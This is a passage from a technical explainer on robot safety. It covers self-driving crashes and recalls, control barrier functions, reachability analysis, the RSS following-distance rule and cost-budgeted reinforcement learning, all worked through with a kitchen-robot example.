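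| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, would normally follow that lane. Each time the class changed, the software discarded the past positions. It gave no goal to objects it classified as "other", treated them as stationary, and ignored them as obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path.

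The software didn't assign an explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either. It could still predict that someone would cross there, but only from measured speeds and only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. It never classified the woman as one. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for jaywalkers.

The car had room to stop when it was 74 m away, 3.9 seconds before the impact. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could build up to 5 m/s³. At the car's speed of about 20 m/s, those limits give a stopping distance of roughly 42 m, not counting any computer delay. The software could have used the available distance to stop if it had predicted that the woman would keep walking.

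By the time the software placed the woman in the car's path, only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Avoiding her would have required harder braking than the limits allowed. Uber had programmed the software to hold back for one second because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, if a collision was still unavoidable within the limits, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The operator was supposed to intervene, but she was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

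Volvo later simulated how its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, would have responded. The braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walks in a straight line at constant speed, so it probably overstates the system's performance. Still, it suggests that a production car's built-in braking could have prevented the death. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when the class changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if that only makes the impact less severe.

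### Chains, cones and flood water

Uber's system was experimental and had a person behind the wheel, but Waymo's cars were already driving without one when they hit simpler objects such as chains and gates. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, covers collisions with these and similar barriers. The regulator had asked about seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more, the last in December 2024. None of the collisions injured anyone.

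The regulator described "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid" in another filing on the same software, quoted in Carscoops' *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Kept Hitting Objects You See But They Don’t*.

Waymo attributed the collisions to how its system had detected the object or responded to the detection, and gave no further cause. A designer would want to know which, because better detection does not help if the software detects the chain but treats it as something the car can drive through. By the time of the recall in May 2025, Waymo had updated all 1,212 affected cars. It told NHTSA that the update had made such collisions significantly less likely.

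Several recalls in 2026 concern hazards that are even harder to describe as solid shapes. A lane that roadworkers have closed may be empty, and the gaps between the cones are often wide enough for a car. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reviewed six events in April in which its cars had driven past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both.

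Waymo recalled 3,871 cars, updated the software in June and resumed driving on freeways. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports 11 further entries into closed lanes since 1 October. Three occurred on 9 November, three days after Waymo changed its operating limits to reduce its cars' exposure to closures. These counts show that the June update did not remove the risk, but nobody can tell whether it reduced the risk without knowing how many miles the cars drove past roadworks. None of the 11 entries caused a collision or an injury, but in November California barred Waymo from the state's freeways.

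A robot can also detect a hazard and still fail to stop for it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that detected possibly impassable water on a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The car slowed down but kept going. As an interim remedy, Waymo stopped sending cars where and when flooding was more likely on faster roads, without changing the driving software. Restricting a robot's operation is often the quickest repair for an incomplete predicate. The owner of a kitchen robot could likewise forbid it to carry hot pans while children are at home.

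Smoke can signal a hazard, but it can also hide one. In June 2026, a driverless Zoox car drove into a fire scene obscured by heavy smoke, then braked hard and tried to steer away. The company found no other such event and updated all 105 cars, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). In a kitchen, steam from a pan could similarly hide the cook. The designer has to decide what the robot assumes about a region it cannot see into, and it is dangerous to assume the region is empty.

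The robot also has to remember what it has just seen. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision in which a Waymo car was following a traffic officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. If the cook disappears behind a cupboard door, the robot should assume the cook is still there, and possibly walking towards it.

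### When simple geometry is enough

There is a good case for keeping the predicate simple, even though these failures can seem to call for software that interprets more of the scene, including obstacle rules written by language models. The separation rule is a few lines of arithmetic that a computer can easily repeat in every control cycle. An inspector can check it by moving a dummy towards the robot at 1.6 m/s and measuring the gap that remains when the robot stops. If the result is wrong, the inspector has only a handful of numbers to examine. A rule that depends on recognising thousands of kinds of object is much harder to audit.

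The Tempe crash supports this view to some extent. Uber's software lost track of the woman's movement because it kept reclassifying her, although her classification hardly mattered, since she was moving into the car's path. A rule that treats every solid object as an obstacle and projects its measured movement forward does not require the software to identify the object. However, such a rule also triggers on drifting plastic bags and on reflections that look solid, and Uber gave these false alarms as its reason for delaying the brakes. A designer who wants a simple predicate has to accept more unnecessary stops or find sensors that produce fewer false alarms.

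Simple geometry works best in places like a fenced factory cell, where the designer knows every object and workers enter at a walking pace through monitored openings. The main danger there is a blow from a moving arm, and stopping the arm removes it. The kitchen robot meets those conditions only when it is carrying something cold and harmless and no one is likely to run. Wet floors and trailing cords need separate rules, because distance is not a useful measure for them.

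A designer can use geometry for one part of a system and learning for another. Derajić starts from the measured distance to the obstacles and subtracts a correction, computed by a neural network, to account for the robot's speed and limited steering and braking. The correction is never negative, so even a badly trained network cannot make a position inside a known obstacle look safe. The network can still underestimate how early the robot needs to brake. The protection also applies only to obstacles that the software has represented, so if the software misses a chain, the system treats that space as free.

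## Choosing the motion model and checking that the robot can stay safe

Once the software has located the person, the filter checks whether the robot can still stop in time. It uses the motion model and the action limits, and both can be wrong. If spilled oil halves the kitchen robot's braking, a filter that still uses the figure for dry tiles will brake too late, and the pan will reach the person at about 0.7 m/s.

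The remaining calculations for this robot leave out reaction time to make the effect of the braking limit easier to see. From 1 m/s, the robot then needs 25 cm to stop on the dry floor, where it brakes at 2 m/s², and 50 cm on the oily one.

### The barrier condition

A control barrier function is a function h of the state that is zero or more on the safe set and negative outside it. In every state, the robot must have an allowed action u that satisfies

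ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that action, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, with a constant γ that engineers call the *gain*. Far from the edge of the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, h is zero and may not fall at all.

Suppose the robot could change its speed instantly, and let h be the gap d. The gap shrinks at the robot's speed v, so the condition becomes v ≤ γd. With a gain γ of 1 per second, the robot may drive at 1 m/s until it is 1 m away, and it must slow to 0.5 m/s by the time it is 0.5 m away.

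In the central theorem, Ames and colleagues state that a controller keeps the robot in the safe set forever if it always picks an action that satisfies the condition. The controller's commands must not jump when the state changes slightly, and h must have a non-zero slope at the edge of the set. If a disturbance pushes the robot out of the set, the controller drives it back, provided the condition also holds in the states just outside.

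Older versions of the condition required that h never decrease. A robot 2 m from the cook could then never move closer, however slowly. The newer condition removes this restriction. Ames and colleagues show that if some controller can keep the robot in a closed and bounded set, then a function h that describes the set satisfies the newer condition there, again provided that the slope of h at the edge is not zero.

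The condition suits filters that make the smallest possible change to the proposed command. In most robot models the condition is linear in the command, so a computer can find that change in every control cycle by solving a small optimisation problem.

### Candidates and verified functions

It is easy to write a function that is positive when the robot is clear of obstacles. Kim calls such a function a *candidate*. It becomes a control barrier function only once someone shows that every state in the claimed safe set has an allowed action that satisfies the barrier condition.

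Most of the difficulty comes from the limits on which commands are allowed. In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015) point out that if the motors had unlimited strength, any function whose rate of change responds to the command would automatically qualify as a barrier function. Ames and colleagues likewise write their basic filter for commands of any size. An engineer who uses that formula on a robot with limited braking still needs to check that a safe command within those limits always exists.

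The gap d is a candidate for the kitchen robot, but like any rule based only on clearance, it fails once the robot has momentum. Braking takes time to change the speed, so the condition on ḋ doesn't contain the braking command. If the robot is moving too fast for its distance, no command can satisfy the condition.

A function that works has to include the speed. Kim gives the classical result for a cart approaching a wall. With a maximum deceleration of u_max, it can stay clear of the wall only if

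d ≥ v²/(2u_max)

which is the braking distance. This suggests the function h = d − v²/(2u_max), and here the check takes two lines. If the robot brakes at u, then

ḣ = −v + v·u/u_max

and under full braking the two terms cancel. So h stays constant, which satisfies the condition wherever h is zero or more. The function is verified, but only for a floor on which the brakes really deliver u_max. On the oily floor they deliver half of it, and ḣ is −v/2 even under full braking. At the edge of the set h may not fall at all, so the dry-floor function is not a control barrier function there. The designer has to replace 25 cm with 50 cm in the function itself.

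### Two gains and a hidden braking demand

For a robot with many joints, nobody can write down the braking distance so neatly. Engineers then often use a general recipe that starts from the gap and applies the barrier condition twice. The first step limits the speed to a multiple α₁ of the gap, so that the quantity

g = α₁d − v

has to stay at zero or above. The second step treats g as a barrier function of its own and requires ġ ≥ −α₂g. Since the gap shrinks at v and the speed falls at u, this works out to

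u ≥ α₁v − α₂(α₁d − v)

which does contain the braking command. The gains α₁ and α₂ are the designer's to choose.

The condition is hardest to meet at the edge, where d = v/α₁. The bracket is zero there, so the robot has to brake at α₁v. With α₁ = 2 and a speed of 1 m/s, the edge is at 50 cm and the required braking is 2 m/s². The robot can just brake this hard on the dry floor. On the oily floor, no command satisfies the condition in this state, so the theorem no longer applies, although full braking would bring the robot to rest just as it reached the person.

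To make the recipe valid on the oily floor, the designer can lower α₁ to 1, which moves the edge to 1 m, twice the distance the robot needs to stop from full speed. The recipe is even more conservative at lower speeds, because the distance it requires is proportional to speed, while the braking distance is proportional to speed squared. On the dry floor with α₁ = 2, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s has to keep 25 cm away, although it could stop in just over 6 cm.

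A high gain lets the robot work closer to people, but tests may not reveal that it leaves the robot too little room to stop. Suppose the designer sets both gains to 5. At 1 m/s the edge is then 20 cm from the person, which is too close for the robot to stop even on the dry floor. The engineer tests the filter by starting the robot 3 m from the person and telling it to keep driving at 1 m/s. The filter starts to brake at 40 cm, early enough that the braking never exceeds 1.84 m/s². The robot slows down smoothly, and the engineer could repeat this run a thousand times without a collision.

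In this run, the filter is active from 3 m away and slows the robot well before it gets within 20 cm, so the robot never reaches the state that breaks the guarantee. It can still reach that state if the cook steps out from behind the fridge door right in front of the robot.

### What Kim's simulations show

Kim tested these points on simulated robots in a square room 10 m wide. Each trial placed ten round obstacles at random, and each setting had 100 trials. Three kinds of robot had to reach a goal:

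- a disc that can change its velocity instantly, known as a *single integrator*
- a three-link arm whose joints can change speed instantly
- a disc with momentum that can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s², known as a *double integrator*

Kim gave each robot either a barrier condition or a naive constraint. The naive constraint only requires that the robot be outside every obstacle one time step (0.01 s) later, except that for the disc with momentum it applies two steps later.

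The first two robots never collided, whichever constraint they used. The disc with momentum collided in 87% to 93% of trials under the naive constraint, even with its speed limited to 1 m/s. At that speed it needs 10 cm to stop, but it covers only 2 cm in two time steps, so the constraint usually takes effect too late.

With the second-order barrier condition, the result depended on the gains, which Kim set equal to each other, and on the speed limit. The table gives the percentage of trials that ended in a collision:

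| Gain | 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s | 4 m/s | 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 31 | 33 | 32 | 30 |
| 4 | 17 | 68 | 68 | 63 | 60 |
| 5 | 50 | 80 | 82 | 77 | 74 |

The absence of collisions at gains of 1 and 2 does not show that those gains are safe. On a straight approach at 5 m/s, a gain of 2 requires 10 m/s² of braking at the edge of the set, twice what this robot has. The comparison is rough because the simulated robots steer around obstacles, but there were probably no collisions because none of the 100 trials reached such a state. Kim also takes a collision as proof that the tuning is invalid for those conditions, but draws no conclusion from an absence of collisions.

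Monitoring whether the optimisation finds an answer also doesn't help much. With a gain of 3 and a speed limit of 2 m/s, 31 trials ended in a collision and none ended because the solver had no feasible command. Across all settings, at most 8% of trials ended for that reason.

### When the model makes safety trivial

The arm's perfect record is the most useful result for judging papers on safe manipulation. Many research arms have a fast inner controller that makes each joint follow a commanded speed, so engineers often model the arm as if the joints reached that speed instantly. In this *kinematic* model, a command of zero stops the arm instantly. As long as nothing else moves, every collision-free position is therefore safe, and almost any rule will prevent collisions.

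A problem arises when a paper proves a theorem for robots in general, including those with momentum, and then tests it on a kinematic arm. Kim describes this pattern as a common gap. The experiment would have succeeded even without the theorem.

Whether the kinematic model is acceptable depends on the stopping distance it leaves out. If an arm can decelerate at 5 m/s² and moves at 0.15 m/s, the limit for a trapped hand, it stops in a little over 2 mm. A designer can cover that with a small margin. For the kitchen robot's base at 1 m/s, the model leaves out 25 cm of stopping distance.

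The argument fails when people move, even if the robot can stop instantly. Kim treats people's motion as a drift that the robot doesn't control, so the proof again depends on an assumed walking speed and on whether the robot can get out of the way fast enough.

Readers can also use Kim's advice to authors to assess a paper. They can check whether the paper states the exact set and the range of speeds for which it claims safety, and whether it shows that an allowed command exists everywhere in that set. They can also check whether the proof holds for a computer that updates the command only at intervals, or just for one that reacts continuously.

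### Computing the unsafe set

With a barrier function, the designer proposes a safe set and then has to check it. Reachability analysis computes the set from the failure set, the motion model and the action limits. It assigns each state s a value V(s), the smallest margin to failure that the robot will ever have from there on if it acts as well as possible. The value satisfies

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

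where ℓ(s) is the margin right now, here the gap d, and f(s, a) is the state that follows when the robot takes action a. The robot's worst moment is either now or later, so the formula takes the smaller of the two. The maximum is there because the robot may choose its action.

To solve this, the computer starts with V = ℓ everywhere and applies the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. For the kitchen robot moving at 1 m/s on the dry floor, 20 cm from the person, the value starts at 20 cm. With time steps of 0.1 s, the first pass lowers it to 11 cm, because even under full braking the robot will be that close one step later. The next passes give 4, −1, −4 and −5 cm. The value turns negative on the third pass, which marks the state as unsafe, and settles at −5 cm because the robot needs 25 cm to stop and has only 20.

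Whenever the robot is approaching, the values settle at d − v²/4. This is the verified barrier function for the dry floor, and the designer did not have to guess it. If the designer enters a braking limit of 1 m/s², the result is d − v²/2 instead.

The method can also include a disturbance, such as a person who moves or a slippery floor. The calculation then assumes that the disturbance is always the worst possible within limits that someone has to choose.

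The designer also chooses the failure set and the motion model. Derajić is careful to describe the negative states as those in which a collision is unavoidable "under the assumed models".

The main obstacle is the memory and time needed to compute V. The usual method stores V on a grid. With 100 grid points for each number in the state, the kitchen robot, whose state has two numbers, needs 10,000 entries. The state of an arm with seven joints has 14 numbers, an angle and a speed for each joint, so its grid would need 10²⁸ entries, far more than any computer can hold. Even for small robots, Derajić found the calculation too slow to repeat each time the robot sees a new arrangement of obstacles, so he solves many examples in advance and trains a neural network to reproduce the answers.

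For robots described by more numbers, up to 13, Derajić replaces the grid with a search. In many robot models, the best action is always at an extreme of the allowed range, such as full braking or full acceleration, so the search only has to try the extremes. It can run in parallel on modern hardware, and he trains the network on the results. He rightly calls the resulting functions "barrier candidates", since a neural network's approximation still has to be verified.

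An engineer whose robot is a simple moving base can therefore compute the unsafe set directly, and should do so. For a whole arm, the engineer has to choose between a simplified model that can be solved exactly and a realistic one that yields only a candidate for the unsafe set.

### Margins for a wrong model

No motion model matches the robot exactly. As with sensor errors, the standard remedy is to tighten the barrier condition, here to

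ḣ ≥ −α(h) + σ

where ḣ is now the rate that the model predicts, and σ is large enough to cover the worst effect of the model's error. Alan, Molnar and colleagues (2023), in *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty*, list eleven methods that differ mainly in how they set σ. Each requires the designer to know something about the error beforehand. The main kinds of assumption, with examples for the kitchen robot, are:

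| What the designer must know | Example |
|---|---|
| The largest disturbance that can occur | Nobody pushes the base with more than 20 N |
| What share of a command takes effect | The brakes deliver 50% to 100% of what the filter asks for |
| A range for each unknown quantity | The pan weighs between 1 and 3 kg |
| The error of a running estimate | The measured loss of braking is right to within 0.2 m/s² |
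| How abruptly the error can change | Grip does not change suddenly from one tile to the next |

Oil on the floor can violate several of these at once. A puddle changes the grip abruptly, and a thick one may leave the robot with less than half of its braking.

Alan and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong bound by simulating a pendulum that balances upright, with 2 kg at the end of a 1 m rod, while an unknown force of up to 2 N pushes it sideways. The pendulum stayed in the safe set when the filter used the correct bound, but left it when the filter used half that bound. When the filter used double the correct bound, the pendulum stayed safe but used only a smaller part of the set.

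Their theory also bounds how far the robot can cross its safety limit when the designer's assumptions are wrong. Suppose a robot that can change its speed instantly is set to stay at least 10 cm from a person, with a gain of 1 per second. The designer assumes that the person drifts towards the robot at up to 0.1 m/s, but the real figure is 0.2 m/s. The robot backs away too slowly at first, and the gap can settle as low as zero, where the robot touches the person.

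Xu and colleagues had found the same pattern earlier. Under a small, persistent disturbance, a barrier function designed without a margin only keeps the robot within an enlarged version of the safe set, and this enlarged set grows with the disturbance. It includes collisions if h = 0 means contact, but the enlargement is harmless if the designer placed that boundary well short of contact.

The robot's actuators must also be able to deliver what a margin requires. Alan and colleagues define their conditions for commands of any size, so the designer still has to check them against real actuator limits. For example, if oil may reduce the robot's braking by up to 1 m/s², the tightened condition for the dry-floor function d − v²/4 requires a command of 3 m/s² at the edge of the safe set, but the brakes can deliver only 2 m/s². The designer then has to choose a smaller safe set so that the robot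 starts braking earlier, because adding σ to the formula does not solve this problem.

If the unknown quantity is constant, the robot can learn it while moving. In *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, Taylor and Ames (2019) present a method that keeps updating an estimate of quantities such as mass, and prove that the robot stays in the safe set throughout. They tested the method on a simulated car with adaptive cruise control. The proof needs stronger assumptions about the error in the first estimate than similar proofs about stability do. A kitchen robot that has just lifted an unfamiliar pan would still need a valid upper limit on the pan's weight.

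### Unknown weight and friction in the gripper

The wrong model can also cause a robot to drop its load. Suppose the gripper squeezes the pan's handle from both sides with 40 N and the friction coefficient is 0.5. Friction can then hold up to 40 N, about twice the weight of the 2 kg pan. If the handle is greasy and the coefficient falls to 0.2, friction can hold only 16 N and the pan slips, regardless of how far away the person is.

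In *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*, Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025) try to catch such failures by simulating the robot's plan before it acts. In their example, one robot arm picks up a box of uncertain mass and friction and hands it to another arm. They first simulate the whole plan with the most likely values to find the moment when the box is closest to slipping and the moment when the motors are closest to their limits. They then recompute only those two moments for a 48-by-48 grid of mass and friction values.

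Each combination of mass and friction gets two scores between 0 and 1, one for slipping and one for the motors, where 1 means failure. The filter averages each score across the combinations, weighted by how likely each combination is, and the plan passes if both averages are below 0.75. At first the motor average was 0.781, so the filter rejected the plan. The researchers then narrowed the assumed range of mass and friction, as if the robot had tested the box with a gentle push. The averages fell to 0.319 for slipping and 0.367 for the motors, and the same plan passed.

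Testing the load before committing to a plan is a good idea, but the result is much weaker than a barrier guarantee. No robot pushed a real box, and the improvement came from numbers the researchers entered by hand. An average can also hide a bad case, because a box that is certain to slip raises the average only slightly if the designer considers such a box unlikely.

The motor score is also defined inconsistently. In the text, it reaches 1 when at least one motor is at its limit, but the printed formula takes the smallest load among the motors, which reaches 1 only when all of them are at their limits. This may be a misprint, but a safety review should look for such errors. Johansson and colleagues say that the method gives no absolute guarantee, and they leave the fallback to future work.

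### A formal rule for following distance

The most developed safety rules built on an explicit motion model are for cars. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Each rule pairs a condition that the car can check now with a *proper response* that it must carry out when the condition fails (*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, 2022).

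For a car that follows another, the condition is a minimum distance:

d_min = max{ 0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f) }

Here v is the follower's speed, ρ its response time, a its maximum acceleration during that time, and b the braking it can always achieve. The leader drives at v_f and brakes at no more than b_f. If the leader is standing still and the follower does not accelerate, the formula reduces to vρ + v²/(2b), which is the kitchen robot's stopping distance.

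When the gap falls below d_min, the proper response is to brake at b or harder after the response time. An induction like the one for safety filters proves that this prevents a rear-end collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes checking the following-distance rule with KeYmaera X, a program that verifies proofs about moving systems, and translating the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof. The check rules out mistakes in the mathematics, but it does not supply the values of b and b_f.

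RSS aims for a car that never causes a crash, though it may still be in one. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can be boxed in by others, and nothing it does can stop them from driving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that avoiding this situation would mean staying in the parking lot, so they base their aim on the legal idea of a duty of care. If every road user followed the rules and stayed within the assumed limits, there would be no crashes. Mobileye's follow-up paper, *Vision Zero* (2019), extends the approach to systems that assist human drivers, and its guarantee also holds when everyone complies.

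Responsibility is a reasonable basis for sharing roads, but it is different from harm. A child who runs into the hot pan is burned even if the robot did nothing wrong under an RSS-style rule.

### Hills, ice and a reply

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined how the following-distance rule works on real roads. The rule's formula compares the two cars' stopping points, and its original proof assumes that the follower brakes less hard than the leader. They first found that a follower with better brakes can hit the leader while braking, even if its calculated stopping point is behind the leader's.

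Suppose two cars are driving at 25 m/s, one behind the other. The follower can brake at 1 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and the leader at only 0.3 g. The original formula gives a minimum distance of zero, but the corrected equation by Koopman and colleagues gives 1.4 m if the follower is still accelerating during its half-second response time.

Their larger concern is the braking value b, which the formula treats as known. A car can brake only as hard as its tyres grip the road, and on a downhill slope gravity works against the brakes. On a road that drops 1 m for every 10 m, a car on ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1 cannot slow down at all. Curves also reduce braking, because the tyres have to turn the car as well as slow it. If the tyres can supply 0.7 g in total and the curve uses 0.5 g, about 0.5 g is left for braking, because the two forces act at right angles.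 Worn or wet brakes can reduce the available braking further.

Conditions can also change during the manoeuvre or differ between the two cars. The leader may brake on cleared road while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice. A falling boulder can stop the leader faster than any brakes could.

Koopman and colleagues calculated the minimum distance for ranges of braking ability, taking the worst case within each range. A selection, in metres, for two cars at 25 m/s:

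| Follower's braking | Leader brakes at up to 0.3 g | Leader brakes at 0.7 to 1 g | Leader brakes at over 1 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.1 g | 621 | 695 | 727 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 g | 26 | 100 | 132 |
| 0.6 to 1 g | 2 | 41 | 72 |

If the car's motion model were always based on the worst listed road conditions, the car would have to stay more than 700 m behind the one ahead, even on a dry summer day. But there would be no safety guarantee on ice if the model were based on an ordinary road.

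Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already answered part of this objection in 2017. They write that the proof fails if the leader brakes harder than assumed, and that assuming unlimited braking would force the follower to treat every car ahead as stationary. They argue that regulators should set reasonable values, which can differ for wet roads, ice and snow. Such values settle who is to blame when a leader brakes unusually hard, but they don't measure how slippery the next 50 m of road is.

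The critique is a friendly one, since Weast worked at Intel, which funded the study and was testing RSS in cars with Mobileye. Koopman and colleagues also propose a remedy, which is to divide the conditions in which a car may drive into many small regions, such as "dry and flat" or "icy and steep". Within each region the braking values have firm limits, so the proof holds there. The car has to decide which region it is in, using the weather, maps and its own measurements. It might switch to an icy region before it crosses a bridge in near-freezing weather, or test its brakes from time to time.

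This puts all the uncertainty into one decision, where engineers can see and test it. A wrong decision is still dangerous. A car that estimates its braking at 0.6 g or more keeps 41 m behind a lead vehicle with good brakes, but it needs 338 m if its real braking is between 0.1 and 0.3 g. Koopman and colleagues leave the mathematics of switching between regions to future work.

The kitchen robot could use the same scheme with two regions, a dry floor and a slippery one. A brief brake test at the start of the aisle would measure the grip only of the tiles under it, and the oil may be on the tiles next to the cooker, where the person is. Unless the robot can detect a spill from a distance, it should use the slippery region's limits whenever someone is within reach.

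## Limiting harm through a cost budget

A safety filter needs a motion model and a safe set, but designers have neither for many jobs. They can instead train a constrained policy, which only has to keep its average total cost within a budget.

The formal problem is a *constrained Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the present state and action fix the probabilities of what happens next, so earlier history adds nothing. With a reward r_t and a cost c_t at each step t, the policy has to

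maximise E[Σ γᵗ r_t] while keeping E[Σ γᵗ c_t] ≤ d

where d is the budget and E stands for the average over all the runs that the policy could produce. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less.

Suppose the pan is cold and the kitchen robot can pass the cook in two ways. Driving fast earns a reward of 10 but touches the cook on one trip in five. Driving slowly earns 8 and never touches anyone. Each touch costs 1, and the budget is 0.05 per trip, without discounting. The best policy within this budget drives fast on a random quarter of trips, for an average cost of exactly 0.05 and an average reward of 8.5. Whenever contact saves time, the optimal policy uses the whole budget, so a designer who sets the budget to 0.05 gets a robot that touches someone on an average of one trip in twenty.

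### Training with a price on harm

Most training methods turn the budget into a price. The policy learns to maximise its reward minus λ times its cost, where λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. After each round of training, the software compares the measured average cost with the budget and adjusts the price:

λ ← max{0, λ + α(average cost − d)}

The step size α determines how quickly the price reacts.

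For the kitchen robot, a fast trip is worth 10 − 0.2λ on average and a slow one is worth 8, so the robot does better by driving fast until λ reaches 10. Training starts with λ near zero. The robot drives fast, its cost of 0.2 exceeds the budget, and λ rises. Once λ passes 10, the robot switches to slow driving, the cost drops to zero, and λ falls again. Each fast round raises λ by 0.15α and each slow round lowers it by 0.05α, so the robot drives fast in one round out of four. Averaged over training, the cost meets the budget. But the engineer installs the policy from a single point in training, and that policy either touches people four times as often as the budget allows or never touches them and gives up the extra reward.

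A neural network changes more gradually than this two-way choice, but *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) still lists oscillation and sensitivity to settings among the method's well-known limitations. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes several alternatives. PID-Lagrangian also reacts to how fast the cost is changing, which can damp the oscillation. CRPO alternates between raising the reward and lowering the cost, without using a multiplier. Sauté RL adds the safety budget to the state, so a robot that has already bumped into something can be more careful for the rest of the run.

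Even if the multiplier converges, two sources of error remain. The software estimates the average cost from a limited number of runs, and the robot may later work in places that differ from those in training.

### Same average, different harm

Now suppose the pan is hot and compare two policies. One lightly brushes the cook on every trip, at a cost of 1. The other is clean on 99 trips and scalds the cook on the hundredth, at a cost of 100. Both have a mean cost of 1, so a budget on the mean accepts both or rejects both. Other measures separate them (each contact here lasts a single step):

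| Measure | Brushes on every trip | Scalds on one trip in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost per trip | 1 | 1 |
| Mean cost of the worst 5% of trips | 1 | 20 |
| Share of trips with any cost | 100% | 1% |
| Highest cost in a single step | 1 | 100 |

The second row shows *conditional value at risk*, a tail measure. A limit of 10 on it rules out the scalding policy. By contrast, a limit on the probability of any violation, such as allowing a cost on at most 5% of trips, permits the scalding policy and rules out the brushing one. A limit of 1 on every step rules out scalding, as a filter's guarantee would, but it requires the same kind of proof that the robot can always comply.

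A budget on the mean cost still limits how often disasters can occur. Because costs are never negative, a mean of at most d implies that a cost of C or more occurs on at most d/C of all trips. With a budget of 1, a cost of 100 can occur on at most 1% of trips, and the scalding policy reaches that bound. A designer who wants no more than one scald in 100,000 trips could therefore keep the budget at 1 and give a scald a cost of 100,000.

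The arithmetic is correct, but training can't enforce the budget. A policy that scalds someone once in 50,000 trips, twice as often as allowed, has a 98% chance of causing no scalds in a batch of 1,000 training trips, and it then appears to be well within its budget. Tests have the same weakness. Tayal and Nambi run each policy for 200 episodes, and in a test of that size even the policy that scalds someone on one trip in 100 has a 13% chance of causing no scalds.

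### What the cost counts

The designer also has to decide which events have a cost and how large each cost is, and these choices largely determine which policy passes. In the comparison, a scald counted as 100 times as bad as a brush. With a binary cost, where any violation counts as 1, the brushing policy still has a mean of 1, but the scalding policy's mean drops to 0.01, which makes it look a hundred times safer. With a weight of 1,000 for a scald, the scalding policy has a mean of 10 and exceeds the budget.

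Whether the software counts steps or events matters just as much. If it runs ten steps a second and adds 1 to the cost for every step with contact, a sleeve resting against the arm for three seconds adds 30. If it counts a fall as one event, a knife that the robot knocks off the counter adds 1.

Discounting gives less weight to harm that happens later. At γ = 0.99, a collision at step 300 counts for only 5% of the same collision at the start. If the robot spends half a minute fetching the pan before it passes the cook, hitting the cook would use almost none of its budget. Discounting makes sense for rewards, which are usually better sooner, but an injury is just as severe when it happens late in the run.

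### Safety Gym and its successors

Many of these conventions go back to Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. Simple robots moved towards goals among hazard zones and fragile objects, and each step with a violation added 1 to the cost. The usual budget was 25 over a run of 1,000 steps, so a robot could spend 2.5% of its time in violation and still meet the constraint. This budget was reasonable for comparing algorithms, but it didn't correspond to any level of injury.

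The budget of 25 is still in use. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, applied it to a racing task in Safety-Gymnasium, a newer version of the benchmark. They trained each method five times from different random starting points. None of the five established constrained methods they tested both stayed within the budget on at least three runs and earned a substantial reward. Their own method, which adds warnings from a pretrained image-and-language model, did both, but this standard still allows it to exceed the budget on up to two of the five runs.

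They say the cost signal arrives too late. The simulator usually reports a cost only once a collision has begun, and the multiplier rises only after the robot has exceeded its budget. In simulation, a crash just supplies data for the next round, but a robot learning this way in a real kitchen would have to hit people before it learned to avoid them.

### SafeVLA

More recent work applies cost budgets to *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained such a model for a simulated robot that finds and picks up objects in homes. They drew on a collection of 150,000 computer-generated homes and 800,000 object models. Five kinds of event carry a cost:

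- *Corner:* the robot collides with something in a tight space.
- *Blind spot:* it collides with something that its cameras saw earlier but no longer see.
- *Fragile collection:* it touches and disturbs an item in a dense group of movable objects.
- *Critical point:* it causes an unstable object to move, such as a knife balanced on the edge of a table. The simulator finds these objects by giving each one a slight push.
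- *Dangerous equipment:* it disturbs something on a list that includes gas, handsaws and grenades.

Every violation costs 1, whatever its severity. None of the five kinds of violation involves a person, a burn, a spill or the force of a blow. Under a literal reading of the rules, the kitchen robot could drive into a clearly visible cook in the middle of an open floor at no cost. In a narrow aisle, the same collision would count as a corner event and cost as much as bumping a door frame.

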